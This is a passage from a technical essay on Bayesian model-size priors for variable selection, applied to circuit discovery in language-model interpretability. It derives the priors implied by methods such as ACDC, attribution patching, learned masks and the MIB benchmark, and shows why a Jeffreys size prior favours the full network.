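Of the remaining priors in the table, half-k keeps the Jeffreys probabilities for subsets of up to half the candidates and then gives every larger subset the same probability. The hierarchical beta prior starts from a Beta(1, b) distribution for p and treats b as unknown too. The CMG prior draws the size from a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean, and the probability it gives the null model approaches about 0.43 as the number of candidates grows. With 47 candidates, it gives almost no probability to subsets of more than 14 variables, so Berger and colleagues rule it out as much too parsimonious.

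### The case for harsher priors

Other statisticians think that these replacements are still too lenient. One approach keeps the Beta(1, b) distribution but lets b grow with the number of candidates, k. Wilson and colleagues set b = k for genetic studies, which makes each size about half as probable as the one before when k is large. Castillo and colleagues proposed letting b grow faster than k, which pushes the null model's prior probability towards 1 as k increases. A related family, the complexity priors, makes P(S) proportional to k^(−κd), so each additional variable divides P(S) by k^κ.

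Villa and Lee (2018), in *Model Prior Distribution for Variable Selection in Linear Regression Models*, reached a similar form by asking what an analyst loses by keeping a complicated model. Their prior is proportional to e^(−cd), and their default of c = 1 includes each variable independently with probability 0.27. Because this probability is fixed, the prior does not correct for multiplicity. They acknowledge this but argue that an objective prior need not do so, particularly for prediction. In later work they suggested c = log k, which gives the complexity prior with κ = 1. They also considered treating c as unknown and arrived at a uniform distribution for p between 0 and 1/2, which is nearly the same as Half-p.

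The most developed argument for severity comes from Womack, Taylor-Rodríguez and Fuentes (2025), in *The matryoshka doll prior*. They treat every subset as a null hypothesis whose alternatives are all the larger subsets that contain it, and they fix the ratio between the two:

P(S) = η × (total probability of all larger subsets containing S)

With three candidates and η = 1, the full model gets a weight of 1. Each two-variable subset also gets 1, since only the full model contains it. Each single variable gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the null model gets 9 + 3 + 1 = 13. Dividing each weight by the total of 26 gives its probability, which is one half for the null model. As the number of candidates grows, the size distribution approaches a Poisson distribution with mean log(1 + 1/η). Womack and colleagues recommend either η = 1 or the η that makes this mean 1.

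The Bayes factor against a subset that lacks a real variable grows exponentially with the number of observations, n, but the Bayes factor against a subset that contains all the real variables and one useless one grows only in proportion to √n. The prior is therefore most needed to guard against unnecessary additions. If the true subset has d variables, the combined posterior odds of all subsets that add one useless variable to it are roughly (d+1)/√n under the Jeffreys size prior, but roughly 1/√n under a Poisson prior with mean 1, regardless of d. With d = 12 and n = 591, these odds are about 0.53 and 0.04.

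Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez derived much the same prior by analogy with the Holm procedure, a standard method of multiple testing. With m hypotheses, the Holm procedure rejects the one with the smallest p-value if that p-value is below α/m, then the next if its p-value is below α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. They similarly build a subset one variable at a time. At each step they continue with probability α and pick the next variable at random from those left. The probability of size d is then proportional to α^d, which is close to what Beta(1, k) gives. But d variables can be added in d! different orders that all produce the same subset. Correcting for this at each step introduces a factor of about 1/d!, which makes the distribution of sizes close to Poisson.

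The next table shows the prior odds against adding one variable when there are 47 candidates, calculated from the formulas above.

| Prior | Against the 1st variable | Against the 13th | Against the 47th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jeffreys size prior | 47 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Half-p | 47 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Beta(1,2) | 48 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Harmonic | 94 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Beta(1, k) | 93 | 6.2 | 1 |
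| Poisson, mean 1 | 47 | 35 | 1 |
| Complexity, κ = 1 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Complexity, κ = 2 | 2,209 | 2,209 | 2,209 |

The priors that Berger and colleagues recommend differ from the Jeffreys size prior mainly at the smallest and largest sizes, and are almost the same as it at the sizes in between, where most analysts expect the answer to be. For a circuit of 1,041 edges in GPT-2 small, the odds against one more edge are about 30 to 1 under the Jeffreys size prior and under the Half-p, Beta(1,2) and harmonic priors. Under the Poisson prior they are 31,450 to 1, or 10.4 nats. Analysts can therefore treat Berger and colleagues' priors as interchangeable for circuits of that size, but the Poisson prior is not equivalent to them.

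### Too severe to be objective?

Berger and colleagues accept that a prior needs some parsimony, but they want no more than necessary. They decline to call Beta(1, k) objective, because its mean shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which concentrates the prior on very small models. They say the same of the matryoshka doll prior, whose size probabilities fall like 1/d!.

The numbers support them if a prior is meant to express belief. A Poisson distribution with mean 1 gives ten or more variables a probability of about 1 in 9 million. It gives all circuits of 1,041 edges together a probability of less than 10^−2,690, which is more than the equal prior gives them but still too small to be a plausible belief.

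Womack and colleagues anticipate this and urge readers not to treat the Poisson mean as an expected number of variables. In their example, an analyst with 1,000 candidates expects about ten to matter and so sets the mean to 10. That makes η about 0.000045, so once the ten real variables are in the model, the prior strongly favours adding useless ones. The analyst would then need 100 times as much data as with a mean of 1 to learn that one useless variable does not belong. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez add that such priors are objective in another sense, because they follow from a general rule that anyone can apply.

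This disagreement is partly about the word "objective". More importantly, the Poisson prior limits false inclusions by abandoning the attempt to describe what anyone believes about size. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, but the resulting posterior probabilities are then not degrees of belief either, and an analyst who reports them should say so.

### What the comparisons found

Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez tested nine priors on simulated regressions. One set of simulations had 200 observations, between 100 and 300 candidate variables, and 5, 10 or 15 real variables. The other had twice as many candidates as observations, up to 1,000 candidates, of which 4% were real. They repeated each set-up 100 times. The priors fell into three groups by how well they concentrated posterior probability on the true subset. The Jeffreys size prior, Beta(1,2) and harmonic priors did worst, CMG and Beta(1,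 k) did better but still failed, and only the two Poisson-like priors succeeded.

Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 14 real data sets, ranging from 14 candidates and 777 observations to 3,116 candidates and 64 observations. For each, they fitted a plausible true model, simulated 100 new sets of outcomes from it, and measured how well each prior recovered the coefficients and ranked the variables. They also tested predictions on held-out parts of the real data. The table shows the results with their best-performing prior for the coefficients. All figures are relative to the Jeffreys size prior, and lower is better except in the last column, which compares model sizes.

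| Prior over subsets | Overall | Interval estimates | Ranking variables | Prediction | Variables used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys size prior | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Beta-binomial, expected size 7 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.013 | 1.001 | 0.918 |
| Beta-binomial, b estimated from the data | 1.012 | 1.025 | 1.026 | 1.004 | 0.960 |
| Biased coin, expected size 7 | 1.052 | 1.150 | 1.036 | 1.000 | 0.837 |
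| Equal | 1.200 | 1.400 | 1.165 | 1.179 | 1.343 |
| Complexity, κ = 1 | 1.298 | 2.045 | 1.152 | 1.047 | 0.558 |
| Complexity, κ = 2 | 1.787 | 3.652 | 1.444 | 1.255 | 0.406 |

The three beta-binomial priors, which average over an unknown p, scored best overall, and the Jeffreys size prior was the best of them. The complexity priors scored worst, but the overall score somewhat understates the performance of the milder one (κ = 1), which predicted much better than the equal prior and ranked variables slightly better. It did worse mainly on interval estimates, probably because leaving out a weak but real variable sets that variable's estimated effect to zero with too much confidence.

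These studies disagree largely because they scored the priors on different criteria. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez scored each prior on finding exactly the true subset, in data where the real variables explained 80% to 90% of the variation. With effects that strong, a severe prior excludes few real variables, and its score improves a lot because it excludes useless ones. Porwal and Raftery scored estimates and predictions, which get worse when a model omits real effects. They built their true models from variables that reached 5% significance in the original data, so some of the real effects were probably weak enough for a severe prior to exclude. Neither study shows which prior is best in general. Porwal and Raftery also left out the Half-p, harmonic and Poisson priors, so their results support the beta-binomial family more than any particular replacement for Jeffreys's choice.

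### When an estimated inclusion rate collapses

Empirical Bayes estimates p from the data instead of fixing it in advance. But Scott and Berger proved that the estimate is exactly 1 whenever the full model has the largest marginal likelihood. Every smaller subset then has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the data.

A collapse differs from what went wrong in the obesity study. Under equal priors, the most probable subset is the one with the largest marginal likelihood, which in that study had 15 variables. The condition for a collapse was therefore absent, and the full model was the most probable only because the Jeffreys size prior gave it extra prior probability. Even then, its posterior probability was at most 20%, whereas in a collapse the full model reaches 100% without any extra prior probability.

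The estimate of p is also often exactly 0 or 1. Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 data sets at each of four sample sizes, with 14 candidates and a true p drawn at random between 0 and 1. The estimate was exactly 0 or 1 in 16% of cases with 16 observations and in almost 15% with 60. When they drew p mostly from values near 0 and 1, nearly half the estimates were exactly 0 or 1. The extreme model may well have been right in most of those cases, but the data did not justify certainty about it.

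Empirical Bayes can work well when it does not collapse. Porwal and Raftery's second-best alternative to the Jeffreys size prior used it to estimate b in a Beta(1, b) distribution, and took about three times the computing time. By the same argument as before, though, this estimate can still collapse, because the prior puts all its weight on the full model as b approaches zero and on the null model as b grows without limit.

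### A short guide for regression

- Report inclusion probabilities and the median-probability model, whichever prior you use. In the obesity study, this choice mattered more than the choice among seven of the eight priors.
- For a list in which every candidate has a scientific case behind it, Beta(1,2) is a simple default. *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP* describes a free statistics program, JASP, that uses the Jeffreys size prior by default and lets the user change both parameters of the Beta distribution. Changing the second from 1 to 2 is enough.
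- Use Half-p if nobody would believe a model containing most of the candidates.
- The harmonic prior suits long lists that nobody has vetted, but its highest-probability model needs checking, since it can be the full one.
- If the aim is to name exactly the right variables, the effects are strong, and there are about as many candidates as observations or more, a Poisson prior with mean 1 has the best evidence behind it. Expect it to miss weak effects.
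- For prediction, or for estimating coefficients by averaging over many subsets, the Jeffreys size prior remains a good choice.
- Avoid equal priors once there are more than a handful of candidates, and discard an empirical-Bayes analysis if the estimated inclusion rate is 0 or 1.
- If the full model comes out on top, divide its prior probability by that of the best smaller subset. A ratio in the billions means that the prior may have chosen the model.

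## The priors implied by existing circuit and feature selection methods

Every method for finding circuits requires some improvement before it keeps a component, even if it states no prior, and from that requirement one can work out which prior would have led to the same choice. George and Foster (2000) did this for regression in *Calibration and Empirical Bayes Variable Selection*, showing that AIC, BIC and other criteria with a fixed penalty per variable pick the most probable subset under particular prior settings that their users never chose. The circuit papers discussed below do not make this calculation, so the priors given for them are derived from their selection rules.

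### A common score for circuits

Circuits need a stand-in for the marginal likelihood, since they have no coefficients to average over. Suppose a researcher runs the full network on n prompts and draws one output per prompt from its predicted distribution. The expected log probability that a circuit C gives to those outputs is −n × KL(C) minus a constant. Here KL(C) is the KL divergence from the full network's output distribution to the circuit's, averaged over prompts. The constant is the randomness in the full network's own outputs, which is the same for every circuit. Dropping it and adding the log prior gives

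Score(C) = −n × KL(C) + log P(C)

Adding one component to C, to make C⁺, raises the score only if

n × [KL(C) − KL(C⁺)] > log [P(C) / P(C⁺)]

The right-hand side is the size penalty in nats. The first term of the score has no Ockham effect, so any size penalty must come from the prior. The full network always does best on the first term because its KL divergence is zero.

The number of prompts is also a much less reliable sample size than the number of observations in a regression. A researcher can generate any number of IOI sentences from a few templates, and each one adds to n as if it were independent evidence.

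Under the equal prior the size penalty is zero, so adding any edge that reduces the KL divergence improves the score. Under the Jeffreys size prior the penalty for adding an edge is log[(k − d)/(d + 1)]. For the k = 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that is 10.4 nats for the first edge, 5.1 nats once the circuit has d = 200 edges, and 3.3 nats at 1,158 edges, the size of the circuit that Chen and colleagues found. With 100 prompts, an edge would have to reduce the average KL divergence by 0.104, 0.051 and 0.033 nats respectively to offset the penalty.

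For comparison, the regression criterion AIC imposes a penalty of 1 nat per variable. In *The Risk Inflation Criterion for Multiple Regression*, Foster and George proposed a penalty of log k nats per variable, where k is the number of candidates. For GPT-2 small's edges, that is 10.4 nats, which equals the Jeffreys penalty on the first edge, but Foster and George's penalty stays the same for every later edge.

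### Pruning with a threshold

Suppose a method keeps an edge only if removing it would raise the average KL divergence by at least t. On the common score this is a constant penalty of nt nats per edge. A constant penalty is what the biased-coin prior gives, so setting nt equal to log[(1 − p)/p] and solving for p yields

p = 1 / (1 + e^(nt))

With 100 prompts and a threshold of 0.05, the penalty is 5 nats per edge, and the prior probability p that an edge belongs to the circuit is 0.0067. The expected circuit size is then about 217 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. It would be ten times larger on a graph with ten times as many edges, because the threshold is not adjusted for the number of candidate edges. The Jeffreys penalty also equals 5 nats at about 217 edges, but it is higher for smaller circuits and lower for larger ones.

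The implied prior depends heavily on n. With 200 prompts instead of 100, the same threshold implies an expected 1.5 edges. Yet the method would keep nearly the same circuit, because the averages over 100 and 200 prompts are about the same. A researcher with a fixed prior would halve the threshold when doubling the number of prompts.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery; Conmy et al., 2023) is the classic threshold method. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt and removes the edge if the KL divergence rises by less than the threshold. Each removal raises the score under the matching biased-coin prior. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges.

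In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied ACDC to five Pythia models on a copying task, where the model must repeat a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. For each model, they tried 11 thresholds on up to 256 prompts and chose one by weighing circuit size against KL divergence. Their thresholds and circuit sizes give the following penalties.

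| Model | Edges in graph | Threshold | Edges kept | Implied penalty, nats | Implied p | Jeffreys penalty at that size, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 (33%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,399 (12%) | 0.16 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,465 (4.3%) | 0.06 | 0.48 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 941 (9.4%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
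| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,095 (2.6%) | 0.16 | 0.46 | 3.6 |

The implied priors are close to the equal prior. Even with the 1,050 prompts that Makou and colleagues used for their final circuits, the penalties rise only to between 0.26 and 1.7 nats. The thresholds also tend to be lower for larger graphs, whereas a multiplicity correction would raise them. This is probably because each edge of a larger graph contributes less to the behaviour, so a threshold that suits a small graph would remove too many edges from a large one.

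(Anyone comparing ACDC papers should check which quantity the threshold applies to. The formula that Makou and colleagues print compares the circuit's total KL divergence with the threshold, but their circuits have total divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times the thresholds. Their software must be using the increase per edge, as Conmy and colleagues' algorithm does.)

### Attribution scores with a cut-off

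ACDC has to run the network for every edge it tests, while attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's normal and corrupted values by the gradient, the rate at which the chosen metric responds to a small change at the receiving end. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library of 13 discovery methods, with EAP-IG as the recommended default.

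The researcher then ranks the edges by score and keeps the top d. For example, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, kept the 200 highest-scoring components of Gemma 2 2B, whose graph has over 79,000 edges. This implies a prior that puts all its probability on exactly 200 components, so no evidence could support a different size. This rule limits false inclusions to 200 however many candidates there are, but it selects 200 components whether the behaviour uses 20 or 2,000.

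Even for a fixed size, the top d edges are the best subset only if the effects of separate edges are additive. Makou and colleagues found that in their larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same sizes recovered 79% to 99%. They point out that ranking edges independently can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. EAP-IG does much better on other tasks and metrics, so this result is evidence that selecting the top d edges can fail, not that ACDC is better in general.

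A researcher can instead keep every edge whose score exceeds a cut-off. This resembles threshold pruning, but the scores usually estimate changes in a logit difference, which do not convert into nats. Plain EAP cannot use the KL divergence because it takes its gradient at the normal run, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

### Learned masks

Mask methods attach an adjustable gate to each component and train all the gates together. An open gate passes the component's normal value and a closed one passes the corrupted value. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, minimise

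(1 − λ) × (KL divergence + task loss) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

If we ignore the task loss for now, dividing this by 1 − λ and multiplying by n gives the common score with a penalty of nλ/(1 − λ) nats per component, which is another biased-coin prior. With 100 prompts, a λ of 0.048 gives the same 5 nats as a threshold of 0.05. The advantage over ACDC is in the search, because training can change many gates at once.

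No prior over subsets corresponds to the task loss, which falls as a circuit favours the right answer more strongly, whether or not the full network does the same. Haider and colleagues report that another mask method, DiscoGP, found a circuit for IOI that got 93% of the answers right and favoured the right name by 8.75 logits. But the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's was 6.7 nats, compared with 0.47 for their own circuit. DiscoGP's circuit does very badly on the common score because it performs the task without reproducing the network's output.

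Chen and colleagues use a penalty that looks almost the same, but its size per edge falls as the graph grows. They divide the expected number of open gates by the total number of edges, k, and multiply the result by a constant. If fit is measured as KL divergence, the penalty per edge is n times that constant divided by k.

Suppose the constant gives a penalty of 5 nats per edge on GPT-2 small. On a graph ten times larger, the same constant gives 0.5 nats. The implied p rises from 0.0067 to 0.38, and the expected number of edges rises from 217 to about 123,000. A multiplicity correction would instead lower p as the graph grows. Researchers shouldn't carry the constant over from a smaller model, though in practice they would probably notice the result and retune it.

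### The smallest circuit within a tolerance

Another approach sets a maximum loss and looks for the smallest circuit that stays within it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with small models trained so that nearly all of their weights are zero. In each of their 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. They trained gates on a weighted sum of task loss and circuit size, then searched for the number of components at which the loss was exactly 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

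Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

No prior reproduces this rule on the common score, because the score always trades fit against size, while a tolerance rule ignores differences in fit within the tolerance and rejects everything outside it. One could replace −n × KL(C) with a term that is zero inside the tolerance and minus infinity outside. The smallest acceptable circuit would then score highest under every prior that makes a subset less probable with each added component, whether the penalty was 0.1 nats or 10 per component, so one cannot infer from the rule which of these priors the researcher holds. Under the equal prior, all acceptable circuits would tie.

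Gao and colleagues' gate training uses a penalty per component, but a fixed penalty can select only some of the circuits that are smallest for their loss. Suppose a 50-component circuit has slightly lower loss than a 40-component one, and a 60-component circuit has much lower loss than both. No penalty per component would select the 50-component circuit, even though it could be the smallest circuit with a loss within some tolerance.

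### What "minimal" can mean

The word "smallest" also needs care, because most searches cannot guarantee that they find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (XOR), so equal outputs cancel in pairs. Component v1 outputs x₂, v2 and v3 both output x₁, v4 and v5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ for every input.

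- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. All six components together qualify, even though v6 does nothing.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component goes. The set {v1, v2, v3} qualifies, although removing v2 and v3 together would do no harm.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. The set {v2, v4} qualifies, since neither component works alone.
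- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit anywhere in the network, which here is {v1}.

Greedy pruning removes one component at a time whenever the circuit stays faithful without it. On this network it removes only v6, whatever order it tries the components in, because removing any other single component changes the output. It therefore returns five components, although one is enough.

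Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy pruning always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, since v1 alone is faithful but v1 with v2 is not. It isn't guaranteed to be monotonic under ordinary KL thresholds on language models either. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the right name in IOI, and adding one of them to a circuit can make the circuit's output less like the network's.

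Even with monotonicity, a greedy search is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Suppose a behaviour survives if the network keeps component A, or keeps both B and C. A search that tests A first will remove it, because B and C are still there, and then can't remove either of them. A search that tests B first will end with A alone. Conmy and colleagues report that the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result in one of their experiments.

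For monotonic cases, Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. In the example, {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that meets this condition is the smallest circuit, here {A}. Using only some of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on the smallest circuit's size. In tests on small image classifiers, some circuits found greedily matched this bound, which proves that they were as small as possible.

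Stronger minimality guarantees require more faithfulness tests. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the number of components, or roughly 15 for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A greedy pass takes one test per component, or 32,491, and finding a locally minimal circuit can take about the square of that number, or roughly a billion. A better prior cannot make up for a search that misses the best circuit, so a paper that reports a circuit's size should also state which kind of minimality its search guarantees.

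### Benchmarks that average over sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, avoid choosing a size when they compare discovery methods. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It measures each circuit's faithfulness f on a scale where 0 matches a network with everything ablated and 1 matches the full network. If q is the share of edges kept, the two summary measures are

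CPR = ∫₀¹ f(q) dq and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(q)| dq

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit is from the full network, so lower is better. The organisers of a 2025 competition adopted both measures (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)), and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still reports CMD.

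Both integrals give every size equal weight, as the Jeffreys size prior does, but MIB scores one circuit per size and selects none. Equal weighting is odd for a benchmark of sparse circuits because large circuits get most of the weight. Under the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, the circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges carry 85% of the weight, and the four smallest, each with at most 1% of the edges, carry 1.4%.

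A method whose four smallest circuits were useless and whose others were perfect would therefore have a CMD of 0.014. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods score 0.02 or 0.03, so MIB can hardly tell them apart at the sizes where people actually read circuits. Equal spacing on a logarithmic scale would weight those sizes more heavily. (It would also be closer to the harmonic prior.)

### Sparse autoencoders

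A sparse autoencoder selects a new subset of features for every activation vector. A fixed-count design keeps only the d largest feature activations, which again puts all the prior probability on one size. Gao and colleagues use a function of this kind, AbsTopK, inside their models and in the "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an ordinary one. Inside the models it usually keeps a quarter of the entries, so the count grows with the width of the layer.

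Other designs add a penalty to the squared reconstruction error. A penalty of λ for each active feature amounts to λ/(2σ²) nats per feature if one treats the error as Gaussian noise with variance σ². This is a biased-coin prior, but its strength depends on σ², which nobody has measured. Many autoencoders instead penalise the total size of the activations. This corresponds to a continuous prior on how strongly each feature fires, not a prior over subsets. It gives zero probability to a feature being exactly off, although the best-scoring answer can still contain exact zeros.

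### From method to implied prior

The table collects these results. Its last column shows what happens when the number of candidates grows tenfold and the settings stay the same.

| Method | Implied prior on size | Penalty for one more component | With ten times the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep anything that helps | Equal prior | 0 | Expected size grows tenfold |
| Threshold t (ACDC) | Biased coin, p = 1/(1 + e^(nt)) | nt | Expected size grows tenfold |
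| Attribution, top d | All probability on size d | None below d, infinite at d | Size stays at d |
| Mask, penalty on the count (Haider and colleagues) | Biased coin | nλ/(1 − λ) | Expected size grows tenfold |
| Mask, penalty on the share (Chen and colleagues) | Biased coin, p nearer one half on larger graphs | n × constant / k | Penalty falls tenfold |
| Smallest circuit within a tolerance (Gao and colleagues) | None on the common score | Undefined | No correction |
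| Average over sizes (MIB) | Jeffreys weights on sizes, but no selection | None | Weights on shares stay the same |
| Autoencoder, fixed count | All probability on size d, for each vector | None below d, infinite at d | Size stays at d |
| Autoencoder, penalty on the count | Biased coin, for each vector | λ/(2σ²) | Expected size grows tenfold |
| Autoencoder, penalty on total activation | None over subsets | Depends on activation | No correction |

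None of the selection methods here implies the Jeffreys size prior, because none has a penalty that both falls as the circuit grows and rises with the number of candidates.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The two priors do both turn up in another method for rating components, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be how well the network performs when it keeps only the components in S. The marginal contribution of component i to S is v(S with i) − v(S). It depends on what else is in S, so one has to average it over subsets of the other k − 1 components. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two such averages. For a subset of size d, their weights are

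Shapley: d! (k − 1 − d)! / k!

Banzhaf: 1 / 2^(k−1)

Replacing k with k − 1 in the Jeffreys size prior, d! (k − d)! / (k + 1)!, gives the Shapley weight, and the same replacement in the equal prior gives the Banzhaf weight. A component's Shapley value is therefore its expected contribution to a set of other components drawn from the Jeffreys size prior, and its Banzhaf value is the same expectation under the equal prior.

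In a large graph, the Banzhaf and Shapley values weight subset sizes quite differently. In GPT-2 small, the Banzhaf value measures an edge's effect almost entirely in networks with about half the other edges ablated, which may hardly function. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, so about 3% of its weight falls on subsets of up to 1,041 edges.

Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf value selects a circuit. In the earlier example, where the behaviour needs A or else both B and C, A has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each. The Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Both rankings put A first, but B and C have positive values even though A is sufficient alone, and the values don't determine how many components to keep. The weights on subsets also stay fixed regardless of the ablation results, whereas posterior probabilities shift towards the subsets that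 fit. A high Shapley value is therefore not a high inclusion probability, and someone who keeps the top d components by Shapley value is again using a prior that puts all its weight on one size.

### Do equal priors inflate circuits in practice?

At the usual numbers of prompts, Makou and colleagues' thresholds imply priors close to the equal prior, yet most of their circuits are far smaller than half the graph. Equal priors inflate the size of the selected model in regression, but mostly not here, because a useless edge has less opportunity to look useful than a useless variable does.

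When an analyst adds a useless variable to a regression and fits its coefficient, the fit always improves by chance, by half a nat on average. With a penalty of only 0.16 nats, the figure for Pythia-1.4b, and no Ockham effect, about 57% of useless variables would get in. But ACDC kept only 2.6% of that model's edges. It fits no coefficient when it tests an edge, and most edges have hardly any effect. Removing about 78,500 of them left a KL divergence of 0.50 on held-out prompts. That is less than 0.002 nats per removed edge, summed over 256 prompts, so even a very small penalty is enough to exclude such edges.

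The circuits may still contain unnecessary components. Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits from prompts with rare and common words, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Gao and colleagues also had to remove some negligible components by hand after automatic pruning.

The number of prompts determines how much of this surplus a Jeffreys size prior would remove. At 256 prompts, its penalty for Pythia-1.4b's circuit is equivalent to a threshold of 0.014, about 22 times the one Makou and colleagues chose and stricter than any they tried. The two thresholds would match at about 5,700 prompts. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of Makou and colleagues' circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed performance on other kinds of prompt by at most 5.5 percentage points.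 The size of a published circuit therefore mostly reflects where the researcher set the threshold. Reusing a setting on a much larger graph carries a greater risk of inflation, especially if the setting is a penalty divided by the number of edges.

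## Why a Jeffreys size prior selects the full network

A search for the most probable circuit scores every circuit, including the full network, by minus n times the KL divergence plus the log prior. Under the Jeffreys size prior, the full network gets the highest score, even though the prior looks strict when edges are added one at a time. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding an edge to a 200-edge circuit must improve the fit by 5.1 nats to be worthwhile, which is far more than the published ACDC thresholds imply.

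### What regression supplies and circuits lack

In a regression, the process that produced the data is unknown. The outcomes contain noise, and each subset of variables is a competing hypothesis about how they were generated. Each subset also has its own coefficients to fit, so the marginal likelihood penalizes extra variables through the Ockham effect that Scott and Berger describe.

When we evaluate a circuit, the data are the network's own outputs, so we already know what produced them. The weights are frozen, so there are no fitted coefficients to penalize.

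The literal answer to "which edges produced these outputs?" is all of them, and no experiment is needed to know this. The two results below follow from asking the question anyway. They are derived from the common score and the formula for the prior, and are not published findings.

### The most probable circuit

Under the Jeffreys size prior, a circuit with d of the k edges has probability 1/(k+1) divided by the number of circuits of that size. The full network is the only circuit of its size, so it gets the whole 1/(k+1). Its KL divergence is zero. Its lead over any other circuit C is therefore

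Score(full) − Score(C) = n × KL(C) + log [k! / (d! (k − d)!)]

Neither term can be negative, because the first is a KL divergence and the second is the log of a positive whole number. The full network can tie only with the empty circuit, which has the same prior, and only if the behaviour persists when every edge is ablated.

For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the second term is about 1,214 nats when C has 200 edges and 4,602 nats when it has 1,041. The full network leads by this amount before the researcher runs any prompts, and every prompt adds to the lead. If the 200-edge circuit has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats per prompt, 100 prompts add another 50 nats.

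The equal prior also ranks the full network first, or at least joint first, because the ranking depends only on fit. But it gives the full network no more prior weight than any other subset, so a tiny penalty per edge can be enough to make a small circuit rank first instead. This is roughly what happened with the near-equal priors implied by Makou and colleagues' thresholds.

A researcher might not notice the problem when using a greedy search that starts with no edges and adds one whenever the improvement in fit exceeds the Jeffreys penalty. That search could easily stop at a few hundred edges, where no single addition improves the fit by the 4 or 5 nats required, and never reach the full network. Under the same score, a search that starts from the full graph, as ACDC does, would return the whole network unless removing a single edge improved the fit by more than 10.4 nats, because the prior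 favours keeping the last edge by 32,491 to 1.

The full model can also win in a regression, as it did in Berger and colleagues' obesity study. The data in that study provided evidence against the full model, but it was about one to four nats too weak to overcome the prior. In a circuit search scored this way, the data cannot provide any evidence against the full network.

### Edges that do nothing

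The most probable subset is often a poor summary, so we look at the inclusion probabilities instead. Suppose a behaviour needs s particular edges and the rest are inert, meaning that keeping or ablating them changes nothing. Suppose also that there are enough prompts to rule out every circuit that lacks a needed edge. All the remaining circuits fit perfectly, so the posterior is the prior restricted to circuits that contain the s needed edges.

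The Jeffreys size prior is equivalent to a biased coin with an unknown inclusion probability p, uniform between 0 and 1. Given p, all s needed edges are in with probability p^s. Knowing that they are in changes the density of p from 1 to (s+1)p^s. An inert edge is in with probability p, so its inclusion probability is

∫₀¹ p × (s+1) p^s dp = (s+1)/(s+2)

This is the rule of succession again, after s successes and no failures. Three edges are few enough to check by hand. Let A be needed and B and C inert. Four circuits contain A:

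| Circuit | Jeffreys size prior | Equal prior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, B | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, C | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| A, B, C | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Total** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

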